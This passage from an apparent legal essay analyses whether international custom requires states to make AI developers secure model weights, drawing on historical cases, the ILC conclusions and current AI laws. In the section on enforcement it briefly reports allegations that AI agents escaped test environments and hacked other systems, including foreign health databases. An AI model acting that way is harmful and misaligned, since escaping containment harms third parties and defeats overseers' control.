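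The laws in the survey were not very alike. France's penal code punished anyone whose unauthorised acts exposed the state to a declaration of war or French people to reprisals, and did not mention ships. Dutch law had similar provisions, but the Dutch minister had told Britain in 1867 that no country, including his own, had codified the rules of neutrality. Britain's lawyers, again as printed in The London Gazette, called such provisions "vague and indefinite" and said they could not be compared with the detailed British and American acts. They also objected that nobody could judge how well a foreign law worked without knowing that country's courts and administration in detail. The International Law Commission similarly notes in its commentary that how a state interprets and applies a law may matter more than the text.

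The arbitrators relied on none of these foreign laws in their award. The Tribunal of Arbitration's *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* (1872) applied the treaty's rules and held that a neutral must exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" its failure would create for either side in the war. It also rejected Britain's excuse that its law gave it too little power to act. All five arbitrators found Britain at fault over the *Alabama* itself, though Cockburn gave his own reasons. The tribunal voted four to one to award the United States $15.5 million in gold for all the ships together.

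The award's ruling that a state cannot escape an existing duty by failing to legislate helps B. If A says it could not inspect the AI company because no statute allowed inspections, B can reply that Britain lost with a similar excuse, and that even Cockburn, who dissented on much else, agreed that a gap in domestic law was no defence. But B must first prove that A owed it a duty, and the award does not show that such a duty exists because other states have legislated.

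The arbitration also shows how much a warning matters. American diplomats had warned Britain about the *Alabama* while it was being built, and Britain acted too late. The *Shenandoah*, by contrast, left London as a merchant ship called the *Sea King* and became a Confederate cruiser near Madeira. The arbitrators unanimously found no lack of diligence by Britain up to that point. By three votes to two, they held Britain responsible only for what the ship did after leaving Melbourne, where it had secretly taken on more men. If nobody had warned A that its company was a target, A could compare its position to Britain's when the *Sea King* sailed.

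### Lawsuits against states: *Jurisdictional Immunities*

The International Court of Justice decided *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* in 2012. Italian courts had let victims of Nazi Germany's crimes sue the German state, and Germany complained that this violated its immunity from being sued in another state's courts. Italy argued, among other things, that custom no longer gave a state immunity for deaths, injuries or damage it caused on the territory of the state where it was being sued.

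The International Law Commission recounts that the court found practice "of particular significance" in national immunity statutes, national court judgments, states' claims to immunity, and their statements while the UN was preparing a convention on the subject. For opinio juris, the court looked particularly at how states explained themselves, such as by claiming immunity as a right or by granting it because they believed international law required them to.

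The parties had referred the International Court of Justice to ten states with immunity statutes. Nine of the statutes denied immunity for deaths, injuries and damage on the state's own territory, and Pakistan's had no such provision. These nine gave Italy only limited support, because its case concerned armed forces during a war, and the British and Singaporean statutes expressly excluded the acts of foreign armed forces. National court judgments were more relevant, and most of the courts that had considered claims of this kind had upheld immunity. The International Court of Justice found against Italy by twelve votes to three.

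Italy had difficulty because the statutes agreed on a broader question than the one before the court. B could have the same problem with laws about AI safety in general, or laws that require a company to publish a security policy but not to have good security. Such laws might show that many governments worry about AI, but not that those governments follow in practice the rule B alleges.

The judgment also poses a difficulty for B. The court observed that states sometimes grant more immunity than international law requires, and that such a grant "sheds no light" on what custom requires because it is not made from opinio juris. Cockburn had made a similar argument about neutrality laws 140 years earlier.

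Some statutes are still useful evidence despite the remark. A statute that removes foreign states' immunity is easier to interpret than one that grants them extra immunity, because it would violate their rights if custom still protected them. A parliament that removes immunity is at least acting as though international law allows it. A weight-security law provides no similar evidence, because a state may regulate how companies on its territory store their files whether or not custom requires it. The law is equally compatible with a duty to other states and with no duty, so B would have to find evidence of the legislators' reasons elsewhere.

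### Criminal laws: the Special Tribunal for Lebanon

B's most encouraging modern precedent is also the most controversial of the four. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, a UN-backed court, tried people accused of killing former Lebanese prime minister Rafik Hariri in a 2005 bombing in Beirut. In February 2011 its Appeals Chamber, led by Judge Antonio Cassese, held that custom now included an international crime of terrorism in peacetime.

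The chamber defined the crime by three elements: committing or threatening a criminal act, such as murder or hostage-taking; intending to spread fear among the population or to coerce a national or international authority; and a transnational element. It drew this definition partly from the criminal laws of countries in several regions, which in its view shared a common core despite their differences. It also relied on treaties, UN resolutions and court decisions. The tribunal had to apply Lebanese criminal law. The chamber used the international definition to help interpret that law, and did not convict anyone of the customary crime.

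Both the prosecution and the defence office had told the chamber that custom contained no settled definition of terrorism. Scholars, including the Australian lawyer Ben Saul and the German criminal lawyer Kai Ambos, then criticised the decision. One objection was that the national laws differed. Only some required a political or ideological motive, and many dealt with terrorism inside a single country, whereas the crime the chamber defined required a transnational element. By concentrating on what the laws had in common, the chamber could make them look more uniform than they were.

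The more serious objection for B concerns opinio juris. A parliament can make terrorism a crime because it wants to punish terrorists, without believing that custom obliges it to or that the offence is a crime under international law. Nearly every country punishes murder, but an ordinary murder is not an international crime. The chamber's other evidence was meant to show opinio juris, but some of it suggested the opposite. States had been negotiating a comprehensive UN convention on terrorism for years and could not agree on whom the definition should cover, which suggests they did not already share one. In 2013, in *R v Gul*, the UK Supreme Court found that international law still had no accepted definition of terrorism.

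The critics have the stronger argument. The decision shows that an international tribunal may be willing to infer custom from domestic laws and international texts together, but it is weak authority for doing so when the laws differ and nobody has shown why states passed them. *The Scotia* is old, but B would do better to cite it because the states in that case had agreed to the same rules and told another government so.

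### A checklist for statutes

Four features made statutes more persuasive in these cases. They are not a legal test, and a large number of statutes cannot make up for everything else, since laws against terrorism were common in 2011 and the inference from them was still weak. For any group of national laws, including weight-security laws, it is worth asking:

1. Do the laws require nearly the same thing? The rules in *The Scotia* matched down to the colour of the lights, while definitions of terrorism varied in what a prosecutor had to prove.
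2. Have many states adopted them, including those most involved in the activity? The list in *The Scotia* included almost every state with ships on the Atlantic.
3. Is the subject itself a relation between states? A collision between ships of two nations is one, and so are neutrality in a foreign war and a lawsuit against a foreign government. A crime committed and punished within one country usually isn't.
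4. Does the statute, or the official record behind it, expressly say that international law requires the measure? Britain's act on ambassadors came with an apology to the Tsar, whereas the preamble to its 1819 act spoke of the peace and welfare of Britain.

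## What AI laws require about model weights, and whose practice they are

As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to the law that B says A should have passed, because it requires developers to secure their most capable models. California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish how they secure the weights and to follow what they published. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but neither takes effect until 1 January 2027.

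B accuses A of letting a company leave its weights easy to steal. A law that requires security addresses that complaint directly, but a law that requires publication helps only as far as publicity makes companies more careful. B therefore can't just count both kinds of law together as a practice of securing weights.

### The European duty to secure

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The American laws set the threshold ten times higher, so the European duty reaches more companies. The duty applies to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. It began in August 2025, though providers whose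 models were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 55 does not mention weights, but they do appear in one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its front. That recital lists model theft and accidental leakage among the dangers to consider, and gives securing the weights as one way to deal with those dangers. A court can use a recital to interpret an article, but a recital creates no duty of its own.

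The word "adequate" leaves a lot open, but a code of practice from July 2025, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission approved, fills in much of the detail. Under its safety and security chapter, a company that signs must set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker its defences should withstand. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a government. The chapter lists measures for reaching the goal, such as a register of every device that holds the weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, encryption, and security reviews by outsiders. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

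The detailed rules are in a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025. A provider that doesn't sign must still comply with the short, general rule in Article 55, and must show the European Commission that it has found another adequate way to do so.

This matches premise 4 better than any other current law. "Adequate" protection is a standard of conduct much like due diligence, and a court could ask whether a particular company met it. But the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If the thieves had copied the model a month before its launch, a company that had not signed the code could argue that Article 55 did not yet apply. The code's commitment, by contrast, covers the whole life of a model.

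### The American duty to publish

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces California's statute in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The statute applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including its cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

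The statute does not set a level of security. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and simply has developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check.

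SB 53 still requires more than publication, because a developer must also "implement" and "comply with" its framework. A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its framework, publishes none, or makes a false statement about following it. Suppose A had copied SB 53 and its company had promised to keep the weights only on encrypted, monitored machines. Leaving a copy on an engineer's laptop would have broken the law. But if the company had promised little and kept its promise, A's officials would have had a much weaker case against it, and the thieves might have got in just as easily.

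SB 53 also fits B's case less well than its weight clause suggests. The framework concerns "catastrophic risk", which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If the thieves directed the model step by step in attacking B's power grid, the attack would fall outside that part of the definition, whatever damage it caused.

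The duty to report incidents is narrow too. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a theft of weights within 15 days, but only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". A's company would not have had to report the theft under this clause while the thieves were preparing their attack, when a warning would have helped B most. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill, would count any theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurt anyone.

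New York uses the same clause on model weights. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the ten subjects, while California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" them. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, thinks the choice of verb may make no practical difference. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

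New York may eventually require more than a description. The act gives broad rulemaking power to the state's Department of Financial Services, which has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The department could use that power to specify what a developer must do, but until it does, B can cite only the statute.

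Illinois's act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York have no such requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the duty to publish a framework covering the security of weights starts later than the act itself, on 1 January 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its published framework, which brings the law closer to the supervision that B says A owed, although the company still writes the framework.

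All three American laws and the European code let developers publish their weights. The American clauses cover only "unreleased" weights, and the code's security measures stop applying once the weights are public. These rules are about theft and unauthorised access, so B can't use them to show that states try to stop powerful weights from spreading by any route.

### China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

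The closest rules elsewhere are either voluntary or more general. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to prevent data theft and leaks. That covers an AI company's servers, though the legislature didn't write it with model weights in mind.

In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft reportedly covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). It exempts technology that is already public. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, October 2026). These controls limit what a company may choose to send abroad. An export licence would not have stopped the thieves B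 complains about, who took the weights without the company's consent.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to set up a way to respond to safety incidents. A regulator might expect developers to treat the theft of weights as one of those risks, but the act does not expressly require them to secure weights. Japan's 2025 AI law asks businesses to cooperate with government policy and has no penalties. The UK has no statute on frontier models, but in January 2025 its government published a voluntary code on AI cyber security that asks developers to identify, track and protect their assets, including models.

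| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | What is required | Maximum penalty | Status and enforcement in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; no reported penalty |
| New York | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same, described "in detail" | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
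| European Union | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026, none reported |
| China | Network operators; under the draft controls, exporters of 23 AI technologies | Prevent theft and leakage of data; under the draft, follow export controls | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | Cybersecurity Law in force; export controls at the draft stage, with advance registration |
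| South Korea | Developers of AI systems at or above 10^26 operations | Assess and reduce risks; no express duty on weights | 30 million won, for defying a corrective order | In force since January 2026; the government promised at least a year without fines |
| Japan | Businesses that develop or use AI | Cooperate with government policy; no express duty on weights | None | In force since 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Developers that choose to follow the government's code | Protect models and other assets, voluntarily | None | Code published in January 2025 |

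Laws on hacking and trade secrets are not evidence that states require companies to secure model weights, so B could not use them to lengthen the list. Most countries punish hacking, but those laws place the duty on the hacker. Members of the World Trade Organization must protect trade secrets whose owners have taken reasonable steps to keep them secret, so a developer that leaves its weights unguarded may lose its claim against a thief. That gives the developer a reason to guard its weights but does not require it to.

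### Why domestic laws count as practice

A can't dismiss SB 53 as a domestic matter, since state practice includes laws on a state's own companies. The International Law Commission's Conclusion 5 covers a state's "executive, legislative, judicial or other functions". Conclusion 6 lists legislative and administrative acts among the forms of practice and sets no fixed order of importance among those forms. The Commission reads "legislative and administrative acts" broadly, to cover the various ways in which a public authority regulates, so a California statute and a South Korean decree both qualify.

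Even the British code counts as state practice, because the International Law Commission gives "administrative guidance to the private sector" as an example of the other functions of a state. But the code is voluntary, so it only advises companies. If every state published such guidance, this might support a duty to advise companies, which A could have met by publishing guidance of its own.

The classic authority for treating a national law as a state's conduct is the 1926 judgment in *Certain German Interests in Polish Upper Silesia* by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice. Poland had used a 1920 law to take over property with German owners, including a nitrate factory at Chorzów, and Germany argued that this broke a convention between the two countries. The court held that an international court should treat national laws,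 like court decisions and administrative measures, as "merely facts which express the will and constitute the activities of States".

B can cite that sentence to argue that passing a law is an activity of the state, which is all that premise 1 requires. A can point to the word "merely", since a fact about California or Poland has no authority over anyone else. The court was also deciding whether Poland had complied with a treaty, not whether a custom existed. The judgment supports treating a statute as conduct, but it doesn't show how much one statute proves.

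A might also cite countries without such a law as examples of deliberate inaction. Japan is a better candidate than a country that has never debated AI, because its parliament passed an AI law that imposes no binding duty regarding model weights. But A would still need some record that Japanese lawmakers considered and rejected such a duty.

Premise 1 is therefore the easiest of B's premises to establish. It is harder to determine whose practice each law is, because a customary rule requires the practice of states, and neither California nor the EU is a state under international law.

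### California and the United States

The International Law Association, a private society of international lawyers, said in its London Statement of 2000 that the acts of sub-national bodies normally do not count as state practice. Wood, as the International Law Commission's Special Rapporteur, called this inaccurate. If the Association is right, three of the laws that B would most like to cite do not count as state practice.

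Wood has the stronger argument. The commentary to Conclusion 5 covers any organ of a state, including one belonging to "a territorial unit of the State". The law on state responsibility uses the same test. In the *LaGrand* case of 1999, the International Court of Justice told the United States to do all it could to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, and noted that Arizona's governor had to act in line with the country's international undertakings. Arizona executed him anyway. If the governor of an American state can put the United States in breach of international law, it would be strange if that state's legislature could not contribute to American practice.

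The Association still had reason to be cautious, because a country can be responsible for something its national government tried to prevent. Responsibility therefore does not show what the country as a whole thinks or does. In its commentary to Conclusion 7, the International Law Commission addresses this by giving the practice of some organs more weight than others. It writes that the practice of central government will "usually be more significant" than that of the units of a federation. It also gives particular weight to the executive branch, while allowing for each organ's position under the national constitution.

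On that approach, SB 53 counts as American practice but carries little weight. The US constitution leaves foreign relations mainly to the federal government, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump has also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, which makes it hard to present California's choice as that of the United States. B's best reply is that many of the leading developers are based in California. If the federal government leaves it to California to regulate their security, then California's law makes up most of American practice in this area.

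The New York and Illinois laws make this American practice look more settled, but they add no countries to B's list, because all three laws are the practice of one country. A court would ask what that country does as a whole.

### One EU regulation and 27 states

The AI Act raises the opposite problem, because one text applies in 27 countries. Under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 4, the practice of international organisations can count towards custom "in certain cases". The Commission considers this clearest where member states have given an organisation an exclusive power, so that it acts in their place, and cites certain EU powers as an example.

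The AI Act does not quite fit that example, because it rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, which the Union shares with its members. But the commentary also covers powers that members have not handed over exclusively if they are "functionally equivalent to powers exercised by States", and states ordinarily regulate companies. Once the EU has legislated, its members can largely no longer pass their own rules on the same matter. Only the European Commission can enforce Article 55, so a member state could not supervise a developer's compliance with it.

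A could object that the commentary refers to organisations' practice "in international relations", whereas the EU was only regulating its own market. This is a fair reading, but it would give the EU's laws a narrower role than Conclusion 5 gives a state's laws, because Conclusion 5 includes conduct inside the state. The International Law Commission also says that its references to state practice should be read as applying to organisations, with the necessary changes, wherever their practice is relevant. For these reasons, B probably has the better argument on this point.

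The AI Act is the practice of the Union, and each member government's support for it is also that government's own practice. The commentary attributes what states do inside an organisation to the states themselves, and the ambassadors of all 27 members endorsed the Act's text in February 2024.

These are two descriptions of the same event, so B can present the Act as one act of the Union representing 27 countries, but not as 28 separate pieces of practice. The International Law Commission gives more weight to an organisation's practice when the organisation acts directly on behalf of many members. But the 27 governments accepted one short clause in an act of 113 articles, most of which deal with other things. They did not each study the theft of model weights and decide to legislate, and some of them might never have passed such a rule alone.

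### Company frameworks and secret measures

Much of the public knowledge about model weight security comes from developers' safety frameworks. Under Conclusion 4, these frameworks are not state practice, though a government's reaction to them can be.

SB 53 is a reaction of that kind. According to its findings, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough. California then made such frameworks compulsory. Its order that developers publish and follow a framework counts as state practice, but the contents of the framework remain the company's. The European code is harder to classify, because a company's signature on it is private conduct but the European Commission's approval of the text is an official act.

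Governments may also be doing more than their laws suggest. A's security service might have spent years warning the company about foreign spies and testing its network. A could show a court this work to help defend itself against the claim that it breached the existing duty to prevent harm. The work would not count for or against a new customary rule until other states knew of it, but it need not be public. If A had briefed its allies in confidence, they would know of it.

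The lack of published state practice is a problem for customary law in general. *Second report on identification of customary international law* (Wood, 2014) records that governments at the UN remarked that relatively few states systematically compile and publish their practice. AI security adds a reason for secrecy, because a full account of a company's defences would help future thieves.

SB 53 makes the same trade-off. Developers may redact parts of their frameworks to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets, and their incident reports to the state are exempt from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. Foreign governments can read the statute, but they will see only an outline of how officials apply it.

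### How officials have applied the laws

How officials apply a law may matter more than its text, as Britain's lawyers argued in the *Alabama* arbitration and the commentary to Conclusion 3 accepts. So far there is little evidence of how officials apply AI security laws, and those in New York and Illinois can't apply theirs yet. Passing the two laws counts as practice because it was a legislative act, but nobody knows how strictly either state will interpret the clause on model weights.

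California's SB 53 has been in force for most of a year. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In any case, a private group's complaint is not state practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That criticism looks fair, since SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections of a developer's security.

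The state has since gone to court, relying mainly on older laws. In September 2026, the California Attorney General's office announced that it had served a subpoena on OpenAI (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued the company in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The front of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53.

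The lawsuit is useful to B, but it doesn't provide the evidence B most needs. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into foreign governments' databases of health information, which would mean that a private company's poor security harmed other states. By suing, California has shown that it will take a developer to court over inadequate safeguards. But the case concerns agents that escaped from a test, not the theft of model weights, and California could have brought a nuisance claim even if it had never passed SB 53.

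The first European case may be similar. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. If the Commission used Article 55 to order a company to improve the security of its weights, B would have better evidence than any of the current texts provide. The order would show what a public authority considers inadequate, and A could no longer say that the word "adequate" has never been applied to a real company.

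## Whether so few states can amount to a general practice

Premise 2 requires the practice to be general. The laws that B can cite come from the European Union and three American states. If B counts every EU member separately and treats the American laws as the practice of the United States, the laws represent 28 of the UN's 193 members.

Under Conclusion 8 of the International Law Commission's conclusions on customary international law, a general practice must be "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent". The Commission sets no minimum number of states. A rule on diplomats may need very wide practice because all states conduct diplomatic relations, but rules on other subjects may need less. The states taking part should include those that had an opportunity to apply the alleged rule. This helps the argument that a few states can be enough, because most countries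 have no frontier AI developer to regulate.

Some governments wanted a stricter text. In comments that the UN General Assembly issued in February 2018, the United States objected that "sufficiently" leaves open how much practice is enough. Israel proposed that the states following a practice must clearly outnumber the relevant states that do not. The Commission kept its flexible wording, but under its commentary the practice should still reveal "a virtually uniform usage".

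The practice must also be "representative." To assess this, the Commission looks at the interests at stake and the regions the states come from. B's 28 countries are all in Europe or North America, and most have no frontier AI developer.

### Specially affected states

Some states matter more than others to a particular rule. The Commission calls them "specially affected states", meaning those particularly involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. For a rule on navigation, they include the relevant coastal states and the states whose flags the ships fly. For a rule on foreign investment, they include the countries that export capital and those that receive it.

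The idea of specially affected states comes from the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, in which Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom bound West Germany to a rule from a seabed treaty it had not ratified. The International Court of Justice replied that the practice had to include that of states "whose interests are specially affected". According to *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine* (2018), lawyers usually take this to mean that other states' practice cannot create a customary rule if these states do not follow it, but that their support alone is not enough.

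The United States and China are specially affected by any rule on securing frontier models, since their companies train most of them. The Commission warns that the term does not refer to the relative power of states, so military strength alone would not make a state specially affected. A small country with one frontier developer would also be specially affected.

The warning answers an argument the United States made to the International Court of Justice in 1995, that custom on nuclear weapons could not arise over the objection of the states that had them. *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (Heller, 2018) finds that neither the court nor scholars had ever worked out the doctrine systematically, and concludes that a coherent version would give states in the Global South considerable power over custom. *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* (Sulaiman, 2025) also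 argues that the doctrine can strengthen their voice. China took a middle position in its comments to the Commission. It wanted full consideration for any country, "big or small, rich or poor", that has a concrete interest in the rules and actual influence over how they form.

### The count

B's claim that "most relevant states" have acted depends on which states it treats as relevant and which of those it counts as having a weight-security law. Calculating a percentage makes these assumptions explicit, but it cannot settle whether the practice is general.

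The first choice is how to count the EU and the United States. B can count the AI Act once, for the Union, or 27 times, for its members. If it counts the Union once, it should also do so in the total, which falls from 193 to 167. A court might also leave the United States out of the count of countries with a law, because the laws of individual US states carry little weight as national practice. The United States would still belong in the total, since it hosts the companies.

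The second choice is which states to count in the total, because no official list exists of states where a company has trained a frontier model. The United States and China certainly belong on one. France probably does too, because the French company Mistral has trained models at about the scale the AI Act covers. A looser test would add the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, where companies or institutes have trained large models. These lists are only illustrations, and a court would want evidence for each state.

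| Total used | With the United States | Without the United States |
|---|---|---|
| All UN members, EU counted once | 2 of 167 (1.2%) | 1 of 167 (0.6%) |
| All UN members, EU counted as 27 | 28 of 193 (14.5%) | 27 of 193 (14.0%) |
| United States, China and France | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| United States and China only | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| United States, China, France, United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and United Arab Emirates | 2 of 7 (29%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |

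The same laws can therefore produce any figure from zero to two-thirds. Among all UN members, the figure depends mainly on the treatment of the EU, and the United States hardly affects it. Among states with a frontier developer, removing the United States at least halves the figure, but it makes no difference whether B counts the EU once or 27 times, because France is the only EU member on those lists.

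B has some authority for using the smaller totals. In the *North Sea* cases, Judge Lachs pointed out that 26 of the world's 130 states had no coast and so no pressing interest in joining a treaty on the continental shelf, which left 104. Lachs was dissenting, and the majority thought too few states had joined. But as Heller notes, the majority also compared the seabed boundaries that states had drawn with those "potentially calling for delimitation in the world as a whole". Both calculations leave out states that had no occasion to act.

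When the total is small, each missing state counts for more. Two of the three states follow the practice, but the third is China, and a practice that one of the two leading countries does not follow is not virtually uniform. A weakens B's position further because it hosts a frontier developer but has no weight-security law. It therefore belongs on the list, which lowers the count to two out of four.

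B could try to count China by citing its Cybersecurity Law, which would raise the third row to three out of three before adding A. But if a general law on network security is enough for China, it must be enough for every state, and B would have to survey such laws around the world. B might find a great many, but they would support a duty to make companies protect their networks, which is much broader than the rule B alleges. A may well have such a law already.

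So the total changes the percentage enormously without changing the result. None of these counts shows a virtually uniform practice.

### The best case for a small number

The practice of a few states has sometimes created customary law quickly. The International Law Commission's Conclusion 8 requires no particular duration of practice, and the Commission notes that custom has sometimes developed rapidly in space law and the law of the sea. The European duty's recency therefore does not rule it out as evidence of a new custom. Some time must still pass, because the Commission rejects the idea of "instant custom".

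Space law is B's best example. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and the United States soon followed. Their satellites passed over dozens of countries whose governments had not given permission but did not protest. Within a few years, lawyers accepted that states were free to orbit satellites over other countries, though only two states were launching them. Judge Lachs cited this in 1969 as an example of how quickly law can form.

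The law of the sea developed almost as fast. In 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf off the American coast. Other coastal states made their own claims, and by 1969 the International Court of Justice treated a coastal state's basic right to its shelf as settled.

In both examples, though, a few states claimed a freedom or a right for themselves, and the others tolerated it. B wants the practice of a few states to impose a duty on the rest. Tolerating a Soviet satellite required little of other governments, whereas B's rule would require A to regulate an industry and pay compensation if it failed to do so. It is much harder to infer that a government has accepted a burden than that it has tolerated another state's freedom.

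An Australian case bears more directly on how many states a general practice needs. In 1970 Alexander Francis Ure claimed two uninhabited reefs about 80 nautical miles north of Lord Howe Island, hoping to exploit the oil and gas beneath them. His family later argued that customary international law required Australia to respect his private claim, which he made before any state had sovereignty over the reefs.

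In the Federal Court of Australia's *Ure v Commonwealth of Australia and Another* (2016), the family's best evidence was a single judgment. The Supreme Court of Norway had in 1933 recognised a private claim on Jan Mayen, an Arctic island, that predated Norwegian sovereignty. The Australian judges accepted this as both state practice and opinio juris, because the Norwegian court had believed that international law required the result. They did not rule out proof from a few instances, and thought that even one could theoretically be enough, but said that proof becomes harder with fewer instances.

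The family lost. *Farewell to buried treasure* (Gorton, 2016) reports that Australia could cite cases in which courts had instead dealt with earlier occupation of land under domestic law. The family also relied on a treaty about the Spitsbergen archipelago, which set up a process for recognising older claims, but could not show that the states had agreed to it out of a sense of obligation.

In *Ure*, the Federal Court of Australia required the practice to be extensive and virtually uniform among the states "for whom the rule would have been meaningful". That supports B in counting only states with something to regulate. But the Norwegian judgment also came with evidence of opinio juris, which B still has to find for its statutes. And the judgment failed as proof partly because other countries had handled similar problems differently, just as China, Japan and the United Kingdom have handled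 AI differently.

B might add that courts are less strict in practice than in theory. *A Melting Snowball*, an article on particular custom, raises the possibility that some rules the International Court of Justice has treated as general custom are not general. This may be true, but if the court has sometimes accepted too little evidence, that is at least as good a reason to be careful next time as it is to accept too little again.

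### States that stolen weights could harm

B's small totals include only states that have a developer to regulate. But B may not have one, and it still lost electricity for a week. Any country that depends on networked power stations, hospitals or banks could suffer the same harm. If "specially affected" states include those that receive foreign investment as well as those that export it, they should also include states that stolen weights could harm as well as those that host developers.

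Judges have reasoned this way before. Judges Weeramantry and Shahabuddeen criticised the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons for not treating all states as specially affected. In an earlier dispute about fishing off Iceland, Judge Petrén counted the states whose interests the wider fishing zones threatened, and gave weight to their constant protests.

Counting the states that could be harmed brings the number of relevant states back towards 193. This need not defeat B's case, because a state without a developer can still contribute to the practice. A weight-security law would be of little use there, but the state can demand that other states make their developers secure their weights, or protest when one fails to, and such statements count as practice. If fifty governments had written to the United States and China insisting on better security as a matter of right,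 B's case would look far less like a Western project. B would need statements like these from the states that bear the risk, in addition to the statutes it already has from states that regulate companies.

### What silence can prove

B may argue instead that the other states have accepted the rule by keeping quiet. The International Law Commission allows that a small number of states might be enough if other states' inaction in response also shows that they accept the practice as law. But the test for silence depends on what B is using it to prove.

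If B treats a state's failure to act as practice, it can count only deliberate inaction, which excludes any country that has never considered the security of model weights. Under the same requirement, A cannot count the roughly 165 countries without a weight-security law as evidence against the rule, because most of them are not evidence either way.

Under Conclusion 10, B can treat a state's failure to protest as evidence of opinio juris only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. To be in a position to react, the state must have known of the practice and had time to respond. Circumstances usually call for a reaction when the practice affects the state's own rights or interests, mostly for the worse. California's law governs what companies in California must publish. Kenya has no reason to protest that, so its silence is not evidence of opinio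 juris.

The AI Act is a better candidate, because it also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, and their governments might be expected to object if they thought this unlawful. But their silence would show only that they think the EU may regulate those companies. When the International Court of Justice relied on other states' toleration of Norway's coastal boundaries in 1951, it inferred that they did not consider Norway's practice "contrary to international law", not that they had to draw their own boundaries in the same way. B depends on silence meaning that other governments must pass similar laws, and silence about a foreign law can hardly ever show that.

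Several governments thought even the Commission's cautious rule on silence went too far. The Czech Republic wanted it deleted or substantially rewritten, noting that states often stay silent for diplomatic reasons or lack of capacity. New Zealand and the Netherlands noted that a state may protest in confidence. Israel argued that silence alone can never show opinio juris. The United States proposed that a failure to react should count only if it came from a sense of legal obligation. The Commission kept the rule, but these objections make it unlikely that a court would infer acceptance from silence about other countries' AI laws.

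### A rule for the few

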